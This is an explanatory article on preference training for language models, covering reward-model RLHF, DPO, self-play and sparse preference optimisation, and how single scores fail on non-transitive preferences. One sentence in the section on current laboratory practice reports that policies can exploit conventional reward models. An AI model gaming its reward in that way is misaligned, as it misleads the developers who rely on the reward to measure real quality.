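# Minimax and Sparse Preference Optimisation: Simpler Alternatives to Reward-Model RLHF, and Non-Transitive Preferences

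## RLHF with a reward model, and two ways to simplify it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's comparisons between its outputs. A rater looks at two answers to the same question, or two attempts at the same task, and picks the better one. Training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs like the preferred one. The approach suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as writing a helpful reply or a good summary. It also takes advantage of people finding it easier to compare two answers than to score one on its own. Researchers have used RLHF on robots and recommendation systems, but it is best known for its use on language models.

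In most RLHF, developers use preference comparisons to train a separate reward model that gives every answer a single score, then train the language model to raise that score. The reward model adds cost and engineering work, and using it assumes that preferences reflect a single scale of quality. Two lines of research try to simplify this process. Minimax methods, chiefly self-play preference optimisation (SPO), train a model on how often its outputs beat its own other outputs. Sparse preference optimisation (SparsePO) keeps the single scale but drops the separate reward model, and adjusts how much each word of an answer counts in training. The two approaches have little else in common, and only the minimax methods can handle circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

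### The standard pipeline

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the usual pipeline into three phases. It begins with supervised fine-tuning: developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on good examples of the task. The result is the starting point for the policy, which is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution π(y) over responses y. A frozen copy, the reference policy π_ref, stays behind for comparison. (All of this holds for one prompt at a time, so the formulas here leave the prompt out.)

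Next come the comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces pairs of responses and raters choose between them. The preference probability P(y ≻ y') is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a rater prefers y to y'. It is rarely exactly 0 or 1, since raters disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. To get from these choices to numbers, the pipeline relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, in which each response has a score r and only the gap between two scores matters:

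P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Raters split evenly between two responses with equal scores. A gap of 1 means that 73% of raters choose the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do.

The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l the loser. This is ordinary classification, with the winner as the correct label. Since the formula contains only differences, adding the same constant to every response's score does not change any of the probabilities. The data therefore cannot determine the zero of the scale, and the derivation of DPO below depends on this.

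In the reinforcement learning phase, developers look for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses that the policy itself produces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those same responses. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference would seldom give. The parameter β sets the price of straying. There are good reasons to charge one. The reward model learned from responses close to the reference policy, and its scores for very different text may be worthless; without the penalty the policy can also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Because text consists of discrete choices, developers cannot simply differentiate this objective. They usually turn to a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation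 (PPO), which repeatedly samples fresh responses, scores them and adjusts the policy. That means running several large models at once, with text generation inside the training loop.

### The closed-form solution, and DPO

On paper the objective has an exact solution. Writing the KL term as an average turns the whole objective into the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Dividing by −β gives a quantity to minimise:

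E[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because over all responses it sums to some number Z rather than to 1. Dividing it by Z repairs that, and costs only a constant, −log Z, which does not depend on π. What remains is the divergence between π and the repaired distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only where the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

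π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, or for short π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted according to its reward. For example, if the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that 62% of raters prefer the one with the higher reward. The optimal policy also gives that response 62% of the time when β = 1, but more than 99% of the time when β = 0.1, so the 38% of raters who prefer the other response hardly ever see it.

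Nobody can apply the solution directly, since Z is a sum over every possible response. The contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The unmanageable term β log Z is the same for every response to a prompt. It is therefore one of those constants that the Bradley–Terry formula cannot detect, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What is left is a preference probability written in terms of the policy alone:

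P(y ≻ y') = σ( β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(y')/π_ref(y')) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this expression to the comparisons. Its loss is the average of

−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) )

which is the reward model's loss again, with β log(π/π_ref) where the score used to be. Training needs a fixed file of comparisons and gradient descent. Each step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and the step is larger when the policy's implicit scores put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting mattered: a version without it could make the language model degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

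DPO is convenient, but Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that its loss depends only on the margin between winner and loser, so the winner's probability can fall during training as long as the loser's falls faster. DPO is also limited by what its dataset covers, whereas PPO keeps drawing new responses from the current policy. DPO also retains the Bradley–Terry model, so it still gives each response a score, but derives it from the policy instead of a separate reward model.

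### Preferences without a score

One can describe preferences without any scores at all. The preference margin rescales the preference probability so that an even split is zero:

M(y, y') = 2P(y ≻ y') − 1

The margin M(y, y') runs from −1, where every rater prefers y', to 1, where every rater prefers y. Swapping the two responses flips the sign, so M(y', y) = −M(y, y'). The Bradley–Terry formula turns any set of scores into margins, but not every set of margins can be produced from scores this way.

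Suppose three friends are choosing where to eat. Ana ranks Thai food first, then pizza, then sushi. Ben ranks pizza first, then sushi, then Thai. Cleo ranks sushi first, then Thai, then pizza. Ana and Cleo prefer Thai to pizza, Ana and Ben prefer pizza to sushi, and Ben and Cleo prefer sushi to Thai. For a friend picked at random, each of these preferences has probability 2/3 and margin 1/3. Together they form a preference cycle, also called intransitive or non-transitive preferences. Each friend's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are pooled. No scores can reproduce the cycle, because Thai would need a higher score than pizza, pizza a higher score than sushi, and sushi a higher score than Thai.

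In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that a score exists. Their method, SPO, aims for a minimax winner, which is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. For the three friends, that means picking each cuisine a third of the time. Part of their case against scores is that when raters are evenly split between two options, a small error in the fitted reward model gives one option a slightly higher score, and a policy that maximises the score then produces that option almost exclusively. The KL penalty reduces this effect, but perhaps not by much, as the calculation with β = 0.1 showed.

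Earlier researchers treated preference learning as a game between two policies, each trained to produce outputs that raters prefer to the other's. This "dueling" set-up can handle cyclic preferences, but it requires two models in memory, and its adversarial training can be unstable. SPO also removes the second player. Swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the margin, so both players face the same problem, and Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy can train against its own samples. The method draws several outputs from the policy, compares each pair, and uses each output's win rate as its reward.

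That reward then goes into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. SPO therefore still needs the reinforcement learning loop that DPO removes, but it simplifies RLHF by dropping the assumption that DPO keeps.

SPO doesn't need a reward model, but it may still use a learned model. Something must compare the outputs during training, and people are usually too slow. Swamy and colleagues allow for a human judge, a language model prompted to compare two outputs, or a preference model trained on past comparisons. With a preference model, developers still collect a dataset and fit a network to it. The network reads two responses together and estimates which one wins, whereas a reward model reads one response and gives it a number. A pairwise judge is more general because it can represent a cycle, but it also requires more evaluations. Scoring eight samples takes eight calls to a reward model,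 while comparing every pair among them takes 28 comparisons. SPO's main advantage over standard RLHF is that it doesn't assume a single score per response can capture preferences. How much computation it saves depends on the judge.

*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) keeps DPO's fixed dataset and Bradley–Terry foundation but works on tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model writes. The researchers object that DPO treats every token alike. In a film review that raters want to be positive, "good" and "weak" carry nearly all the relevant information, and "the" carries none. SparsePO therefore gives each token a weight, the token mask, which sets how much that token counts towards the implicit reward and the KL penalty. Many of the weights can be exactly zero. Small additional networks, trained alongside the policy, compute the weights from the reference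 policy's internal states, and developers discard these networks after training. A second variant computes the weights directly from the reference model's activations and has no mask parameters to learn. SparsePO is simpler than the full pipeline because it inherits DPO's simplifications, but it is more complicated than DPO itself and needs better results to justify the added complexity.

SPO and SparsePO are easy to confuse, but the S in SPO stands for self-play, not sparsity. SPO changes the criterion for a good policy, while SparsePO changes which parts of a response count in the training loss.

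### What laboratories use now

For problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, developers increasingly skip preferences and reward correct results directly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the newest type of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text. Open-ended tasks still need some judgement of quality. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of Chinese language models, describes replacing the conventional reward model with a generative one. The language model under training also acts as judge, reasoning about each output with the help of a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging too. The developers of GLM-5, another Chinese model, combine fixed rules with conventional and generative reward models. According to *GLM-5* (2026), conventional reward models give steadier signals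 than generative ones but are easier for the policy to exploit. The same developers left the KL penalty out of their reasoning stage to speed up learning. Open recipes such as Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, still use DPO, though Lambert considers it a route to a solid model but not to the best one. None of this amounts to a move towards minimax training. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 both still train on a score for each answer, and scores put all the answers in a single order.

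## Why a single score cannot represent a preference cycle

The scores in a Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce a preference cycle, as the restaurant example showed. To fit a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, they would have to satisfy

r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)

which is impossible, because r(A) cannot exceed itself. The logistic function has nothing to do with it: any rule under which the higher score wins more than half the time leads to the same contradiction. Nor does a larger reward model help, since the limit comes from the single number at the end of the network.

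Scores also restrict how strong preferences can be when there is no cycle. Write L(y, y') for the log-odds of a preference, log(P(y ≻ y') / (1 − P(y ≻ y'))). The Bradley–Terry model sets L(y, y') equal to r(y) − r(y'), so for any three responses the differences cancel:

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0

If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 88% prefer A to C. If only 60% do, there is no cycle, but the model still cannot fit the preferences exactly. The mismatch is worst in a cycle, because all three terms are positive and so cannot sum to zero.

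### Cycles from consistent raters

The three friends choosing a restaurant formed a cycle with one vote each, but groups of unequal size can form one too. Suppose one group ranks the options A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B. Only the second group prefers B to A, only the third prefers C to B, and only the first prefers A to C. The pooled preferences therefore form a cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the raters. For example, with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, 65% of raters prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

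For their experiments on cyclic preferences, Swamy and colleagues use an even simpler population. Each of three groups cares about one pair of options and is indifferent about the other two, so each pooled margin equals the size of the group that cares about that pair. For example, if 20% of raters prefer A to B and everyone else splits evenly, the margin M(A, B) is 0.2. The cycle survives even if one group is far larger than the others, because the large group has no opinion on the pairs that the small groups decide.

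### A worked example

In the proof that reward-based methods can miss the minimax winner, the same researchers use a harsher set of preferences over three options:

P(a ≻ b) = 0.7, P(b ≻ c) = 1, P(c ≻ a) = 1

Pooling consistent raters could not produce these numbers, so they would have to come from raters, or an automated judge, with contradictory preferences. If every rater prefers b to c and c to a, then every consistent rater prefers b to a, yet here 70% prefer a to b. One person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so in a consistent population the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.7. The example is useful because the arithmetic is simple and the single score's failure is large.

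To fit a reward model, suppose that raters compare all three pairs equally often. The fit minimises the sum, over the pairs, of

−P(y ≻ y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')) − P(y' ≻ y) log σ(r(y') − r(y))

Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives one condition for each response:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ P(y ≻ y'), where both sums run over the alternatives y'

The right-hand side, divided by the number of other responses, is the Borda score, a response's average win rate against all the others. The left-hand side, divided by the same number, is that average according to the fitted model. So the fit reproduces every response's Borda score exactly, and a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Two populations with the same Borda scores get the same reward model, even if only one has a preference cycle.

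In the example, a has a Borda score of (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35, b has 0.65 and c has 0.50. Since only differences between rewards matter, we can make the rewards sum to zero. By symmetry they then have the form (−x, x, 0), and the condition for b becomes σ(x) + σ(2x) = 1.3. This gives x ≈ 0.417, so the rewards for a, b and c are about −0.42, 0.42 and 0.

| Comparison | Actual preference | Fitted Bradley–Terry model |
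|---|---|---|
| a over b | 70% | 30% |
| b over c | 100% | 60% |
| c over a | 100% | 60% |

The fitted model predicts the wrong winner in the first comparison and only narrow majorities for the two unanimous preferences. Its average loss per pair is 0.652, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50% every time and 0.204 for predicting the true probabilities. The best possible scores are therefore barely better than a coin flip.

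Training a policy on these rewards, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks each option a third of the time, leads to the closed-form solution from the previous section, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). The resulting policy picks b about 98.5% of the time, c about 1.5%, and a almost never. A policy that always picks a beats it about 69% of the time, because 70% of raters prefer a to b.

A stronger KL penalty doesn't fix this. At β = 1 the policy spreads its choices more evenly, picking a, b and c about 21%, 48% and 31% of the time, but a rival that always picks b then wins about 62% of the comparisons. The best setting is near β = 0.27, where the strongest rival still wins about 58%. The minimax winner picks a and b five times in twelve each and c twice in twelve, and no rival beats it more than half the time.

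The same fault appears in a milder form when each rater's preferences are consistent. With the groups of 40%, 35% and 25% above, B has the highest Borda score, 0.55, even though 65% of raters prefer A to B. At β = 0.1, the trained policy picks B about 65% of the time and A about 33%, and a policy that always picks A beats it about 59% of the time.

So far we have assumed that raters compare every pair equally often. In practice they compare the pairs developers show them, and when there is a cycle, that choice can determine which response gets the highest reward. If raters compare a with b more than 2.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit puts a first and b last, reversing the previous order, even though the raters' opinions are the same. At exactly 2.5 times, all three rewards are equal and the policy stays at the reference. When a true score exists, the sampling of pairs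 affects how precisely the data determine it, but not which response has the highest true score.

### DPO has the same optimum

The problem remains without a separate reward model. In tabular DPO, the policy has a free parameter for each response and can represent any distribution. Its implicit scores can then match any set of rewards, so minimising the DPO loss over policies is equivalent to minimising the reward-model loss over rewards. With the same comparisons, DPO therefore ends at the policy already computed, which picks b about 98.5% of the time. A neural network trained on a finite dataset may end up at a different policy, but the loss does not train it to represent the cycle. SparsePO has the same limitation because it also gives each response one score.

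Theorem 2.4 of Swamy and colleagues shows that there are preferences and a reference policy for which the optimal policies of reward-based RLHF and DPO are not the minimax winner. Their proof uses the worked example. The theorem doesn't show that reward-based methods fail on every population. If a score does explain the preferences, the highest-scoring response is also a minimax winner, and the two approaches agree.

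Their proof differs from the calculation above at two points. For reward-based RLHF, they assume that the fitted rewards are (0, 1, 0), because the reward model should give b the highest reward and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. A direct fit gives (−0.42, 0.42, 0). The policy picks a and c equally often under their rewards, whatever the value of β, and picks c more often than a under the directly fitted ones. Neither policy matches the minimax winner, which picks a 2.5 times as often as c.

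The paper also calls b the "Copeland winner", a term that usually means the option that beats the largest number of others by majority. In this example each option beats exactly one other, so all three tie. The paper's formula instead adds up an option's margins over the others, and the option with the largest total is the Borda winner. The two coincide when every preference is unanimous or evenly split, as in another example in the paper, but they can differ otherwise. The theorem holds whichever name is used for b.

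Swamy and colleagues note that DPO's actual solution is hard to analyse because no policy can match all three preferences at once. They prove instead that the uniform reference policy always has a lower DPO loss than the minimax winner, so DPO would never choose the minimax winner. The minimax winner's implicit scores are equal for a and b and lower for c. Compared with uniform scores, this improves the prediction that b beats c and worsens the prediction that c beats a. The second change increases the logistic loss more than the first decreases it.

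This result applies to scores fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues point out that RLHF or DPO might find a minimax winner on average if developers kept collecting comparisons from the current policy and refitted the scores often enough. The scores from any one round still could not represent a cycle, but they could change from round to round.

### Reading both responses together

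The most direct way to represent a cycle is the pairwise preference model introduced earlier, which reads both responses at once and computes

P(y ≻ y') = σ(s(y, y'))

Here s is the number the network computes from the two texts. No formula relates the result for one pair to the result for another, so the network can favour a over b, b over c and c over a.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks of this freedom. First, comparing all pairs among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 runs of the network, so the computation grows roughly with the square of K. Second, the network's output can depend on which response comes first. A preference probability should satisfy P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y), but language models process text in order, and nothing in the architecture enforces this rule. Shuffling the order during training reduces the effect but doesn't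 remove it. Running each pair in both orders and averaging would enforce the rule but double the number of runs.

### A vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues propose a General Preference Model that keeps most of the efficiency of a reward model. The network reads one response at a time, but outputs a short list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single score. A fixed formula then compares two vectors. In the simplest version each response has two numbers, v(y) = (p, q), and the comparison is

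s(y, y') = p·q' − q·p', with P(y ≻ y') = σ(s(y, y'))

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of s, a property called antisymmetry. The preference therefore doesn't depend on the order of the responses, and a response ties with itself.

If each vector is drawn as an arrow from the origin of a plane, s is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. A response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those on the other side. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has the vector (r, 1), since s then reduces to r − r'. Its arrows all end on one straight line, so they cannot go all the way round the origin to form a cycle.

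Two numbers per response are enough to represent the cycle in the worked example. Finite vectors cannot give a probability of exactly 1, but a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0.85) and c = (−5.42, −4.60) give 70% for a over b and 99% for both b over c and c over a.

The full model uses 2k numbers per response, treats them as k separate planes, and adds up the results:

s(y, y') = ⟨R v(y), v(y')⟩

The brackets denote an inner product, and R is a fixed matrix that rotates each plane by a quarter turn. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough planes, this formula can represent any antisymmetric table of comparisons among a finite set of responses. In their implementation, each vector has length 1 and the prompt determines each plane's weight, so different qualities can matter for different questions. The network runs K times for K responses, and comparing the resulting vectors takes little computation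 relative to running a language model.

To test the model on cycles, the researchers built four small datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Their model correctly predicted 100% of the held-out comparisons in every dataset. A Bradley–Terry model with the same base network, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B-it, scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Three of these scores are above the 50% expected from random guessing, although the paper describes the results as no better than that. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle, so a single score can reach only about 67%, and the Bradley–Terry model came close to this limit on those three datasets. The results show that the new model can learn cycles, but because the researchers constructed them, the results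 do not show how common cycles are in ordinary preference data. The held-out comparisons also came from the same datasets as the training ones, which makes this a fairly easy test.

The model also beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a general test of whether a model picks the better of two responses. The best version scored 82.29% against 74.85% with Gemma-2B-it, and 91.90% against 90.56% with the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues tried four vector sizes with each base model, and all of them beat the Bradley–Terry baseline on average, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing the best size. It probably doesn't come from modelling cycles either, because each RewardBench question has one preferred and one rejected response, and two responses cannot form a cycle. The extra numbers in each vector may give the network a more flexible way to learn ordinary preferences, which would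 be consistent with the much smaller gain for the larger network.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

One plane of the General Preference Model can represent a cycle, but not a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. Each response is an arrow in the plane. The arrows in a cycle must spread around the whole circle, while the arrows for all the responses that any one response beats must lie within half of it. Such preferences seem plausible. For example, raters might clearly prefer one answer to three flawed ones, but have cyclic preferences among those three.

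Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, deal with this by adding an ordinary score to the vector formula:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀ W v(y')

Here W is an antisymmetric matrix, so the last term works like the General Preference Model. The first part represents a ranking, and the second is meant to represent the rest. The network still runs once per response and outputs 2d + 1 numbers, where d is the number of planes.

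The design rests on a result from game theory: any antisymmetric comparison splits in exactly one way into a difference of scores and a remainder that averages to zero for every response. The score of a response is its average result against the whole population. In the worked example, the average margins against a uniform mix of the three options are −0.2 for a, 0.2 for b and 0 for c. Subtracting the score differences from the actual margins leaves the following:

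| Comparison | Actual margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| b over c | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| c over a | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The remainder is a perfectly balanced cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and it is larger than any of the differences in scores. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this cycle, so the fit keeps only the ranking part, which favours b. The fitted model therefore ranks b above a, even though the cyclic part outweighs the ranking part and most raters prefer a.

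Koriyama and Liang (2026) use a closely related split in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, averaging over responses from the reference policy. They study two methods that train directly on pairwise preferences. One is based on a game between policies, and the other repeatedly replaces a response with one that raters tend to prefer. When the remainder is small, the first step of either method gives nearly the same policy as RLHF with the average as its reward, and the remainder starts to matter at the second step. Reward-based RLHF is then a good first approximation, and its error depends on how cyclic the preferences are.

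Their analysis also shows that the size of the remainder depends on the units. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly leave no remainder in log-odds, but they usually leave a small one in margins because the logistic function is curved. A nonzero remainder in margins therefore does not prove that there is a cycle, although a remainder as large as the one in the worked example is much larger than curvature can explain.

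Huang and colleagues also argue that adding planes to the General Preference Model is an unreliable fix because, for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle that the model cannot represent alongside a dominant response. Their proof, however, fixes the cycle's vectors in advance and arranges them the same way in every plane. A model that learns its own vectors could put the whole cycle in one plane and use a second for the dominant response, as the researchers do elsewhere in the same proof. Their example therefore doesn't establish a limit on what the General Preference Model can represent, though the separate score may still be easier to learn.

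There is some evidence that a separate score helps. Huang and colleagues built synthetic data with four responses per prompt, three that form a cycle and one that beats all three. Models first learned to pick out the dominant response, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The version with a separate score finished the first stage faster than a two-plane General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. A one-plane General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle, as the geometry predicts.

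On RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which the model chooses among four responses, the differences are small:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Score plus cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 55.32–56.40% | 57.12–57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 69.69–70.08% | 70.67–70.95% |

Each range covers two vector sizes. The General Preference Model no longer has the clear lead it had on the original RewardBench, and with the larger base model it scores slightly below Bradley–Terry. The combined model is ahead in both rows, but its best version leads Bradley–Terry by only 1.7 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. In ablations, some versions with one component removed scored higher than the complete model. One reached 71.25% with Llama, above every figure in the table. Because removing a component meant to help can add more than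 half a point, a lead of 0.85 points is weak evidence for the design.

The paper emphasises questions with several equally good answers, where the combined model scored 74.51% with Llama and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%. All the percentages for this category are multiples of 1/102, so the gap is probably a single question. Neither paper's RewardBench table includes a network that reads both responses together, so the tables don't show how much accuracy is lost by using the formulas that need less compute.

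The trained model separates rankings from cycles less cleanly than the theory does. The second term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero across responses. Huang and colleagues checked this in one trained model and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), a considerable offset for vectors of length 1. The second term therefore included some of the ranking as well as the cycles. This need not hurt predictions, since the model adds the two terms together, but it means the size of the second term is not a measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

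Even a judge that represents cycles doesn't guarantee a policy that takes them into account. Suppose developers had a perfect judge for the worked example and rewarded each response with its average win rate against a fixed, uniform mix of the options. The cyclic part would cancel out in the average, and the rewards would again favour b. The judge's information about cycles affects the policy only if training compares responses with something other than that mix, such as samples from the changing policy.

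## How often preferences cycle

A cycle matters to a policy only if it involves responses the policy might give. The practical case for minimax methods therefore depends on how common cycles are and where they occur. Papers on cyclic preference models often rely on earlier work for this evidence. Huang and colleagues, for example, cite a 1969 psychology experiment among their evidence that people's preferences often cycle, but the cycles in their own tests are synthetic.

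### Individuals

In that experiment, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), students chose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. Across the set, the prize fell in 25-cent steps from $5.00 to $4.00, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Tversky showed the odds as shaded sectors of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win and their prizes were easier to compare. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles was obvious. Eight students faced each pair 20 times. Most tended to choose the larger prize between neighbours and the better odds between gambles far apart, so their choices formed a cycle. But Tversky had picked these eight from a group of 18 because their answers in a preliminary session already leaned that way. The experiment therefore shows that some people's choices can cycle, but it can't be used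 to estimate how common this is.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) question even the narrower conclusion. Someone who answers the same question 20 times may hold a consistent ranking each time, but not always the same one. Their pooled answers then resemble those of a group of consistent raters, whose three probabilities in a cycle can total at most 2. A student who takes each step of a cycle 65% of the time reaches only 1.95, so a mixture of rankings could explain the choices. Sampling error adds further doubt, because a percentage based on 20 choices has a standard error of about 11 points. The three researchers re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found many of the results consistent with transitive preferences.

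This criticism matters less for RLHF than for psychology. A rater whose ranking changes from day to day may be rational each time, but the pooled preference probabilities can still cycle, and if they do, no single score can reproduce them. Sampling error, however, can produce an apparent cycle where the underlying probabilities have none.

### Groups

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns*, asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The students preferred x to y by 39 to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29. This group cycle depended on 17 students who had the same cycle in their own answers, probably because each option beat the next on two of the three qualities. Without those 17, y beats x by 23 to 22 and the group's cycle disappears. The result is therefore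 not an example of Condorcet's paradox, in which consistent voters, such as the three friends, produce a cycle as a group.

To estimate how often consistent voters produce a cycle, theorists usually start with random rankings, in which all six orders of three options are equally likely. Three voters can combine these orders in 6³ = 216 ways. A cycle requires one voter with each of the orders A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, or one with each of the three remaining orders. That covers 12 combinations, or 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches

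1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

Random rankings describe a population with no shared opinion, so every pair of options is nearly tied and chance decides the majority. If most people agree that one option is better, a cycle is much less likely. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate*, noted that clear examples of cycles in large electorates were rare, and found one in a poll of Danish voters' preferences for prime minister.

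### Many responses, few labelers

Unlike an election, which has few candidates and many voters, preference training has only a few people comparing the endless responses a language model can produce to a prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are almost certain under these conditions.

They assume that at least three labelers each have a strict ranking of all n responses, and that the labelers' rankings are independent. In one theorem, every ranking is equally likely. In another, the rankings follow the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight λ. A labeler's favourite is drawn with probability proportional to the weights, the second choice is drawn from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds. Under either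 assumption,

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the Luce version, they depend on the number of labelers and the bounds on the weights. The probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but the Luce model offers weak support for this. Under that model, a random labeler prefers y to y' with probability λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(y')), which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with reward r = log λ. One score per response therefore describes the population's preferences exactly, and the cycles come from asking only a few of its members. For example, if three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, 67% of the population prefers the first to the second, 67% prefers the second to the third, and 80% prefers the first to the third. The majority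 votes of three labelers still form a cycle about 2.5% of the time, but those of a thousand almost never do.

The theorem also needs only one cycle among the responses. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, so even a very low rate per set makes at least one cycle likely. Liu and colleagues establish that there is probably no ranking that matches all the majority votes of a small panel. That matters to developers who treat those votes as the target, but it doesn't show that the population's preferences cycle.

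### Language-model judges

Most of the recent counts concern language models that act as judges. Having them compare every pair takes little effort, but a cycle in their verdicts can have several causes. A judge that always picks the first response it reads will produce a cycle if the pairs are A–B, B–C and C–A. A judge that picks at random between equally good responses produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Even a judge with a consistent underlying score can produce cycles if its verdicts are noisy. With the weights 4, 2 and 1 from the example above, one independent verdict per pair gives a cycle 18% of the time.

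Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used an LLM judge to compare different models' answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests the judging model JEV on political science material, including a complete set of comparisons among 80 responses.

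| Judge | Material | Sets of three that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 20.9–22.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Summaries, judged on coherence | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries, judged on coherence | 1.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Summaries, judged on coherence | 2.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Summaries, judged on coherence | 4.1% |
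| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| JEV | Political science responses | 0.8% |

The rates are not directly comparable. *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out some sets of three answers in which one answer wins both of its comparisons, because these sets cannot form a cycle. This raises its percentages, so a judge guessing at random would produce cycles in more than the usual 25% of sets.

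GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to random guessing, and position bias explains much of this. On more than 96% of the instructions, reversing the order of the responses changed its verdict on at least one of the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent, and it produced the most cycles when the three models were similar in quality. Averaging both orders gave it 17–44% fewer cycles than showing each pair in one random order. Some cycles remained even on instructions where the order changed no verdict, so position bias cannot be the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models they compared.

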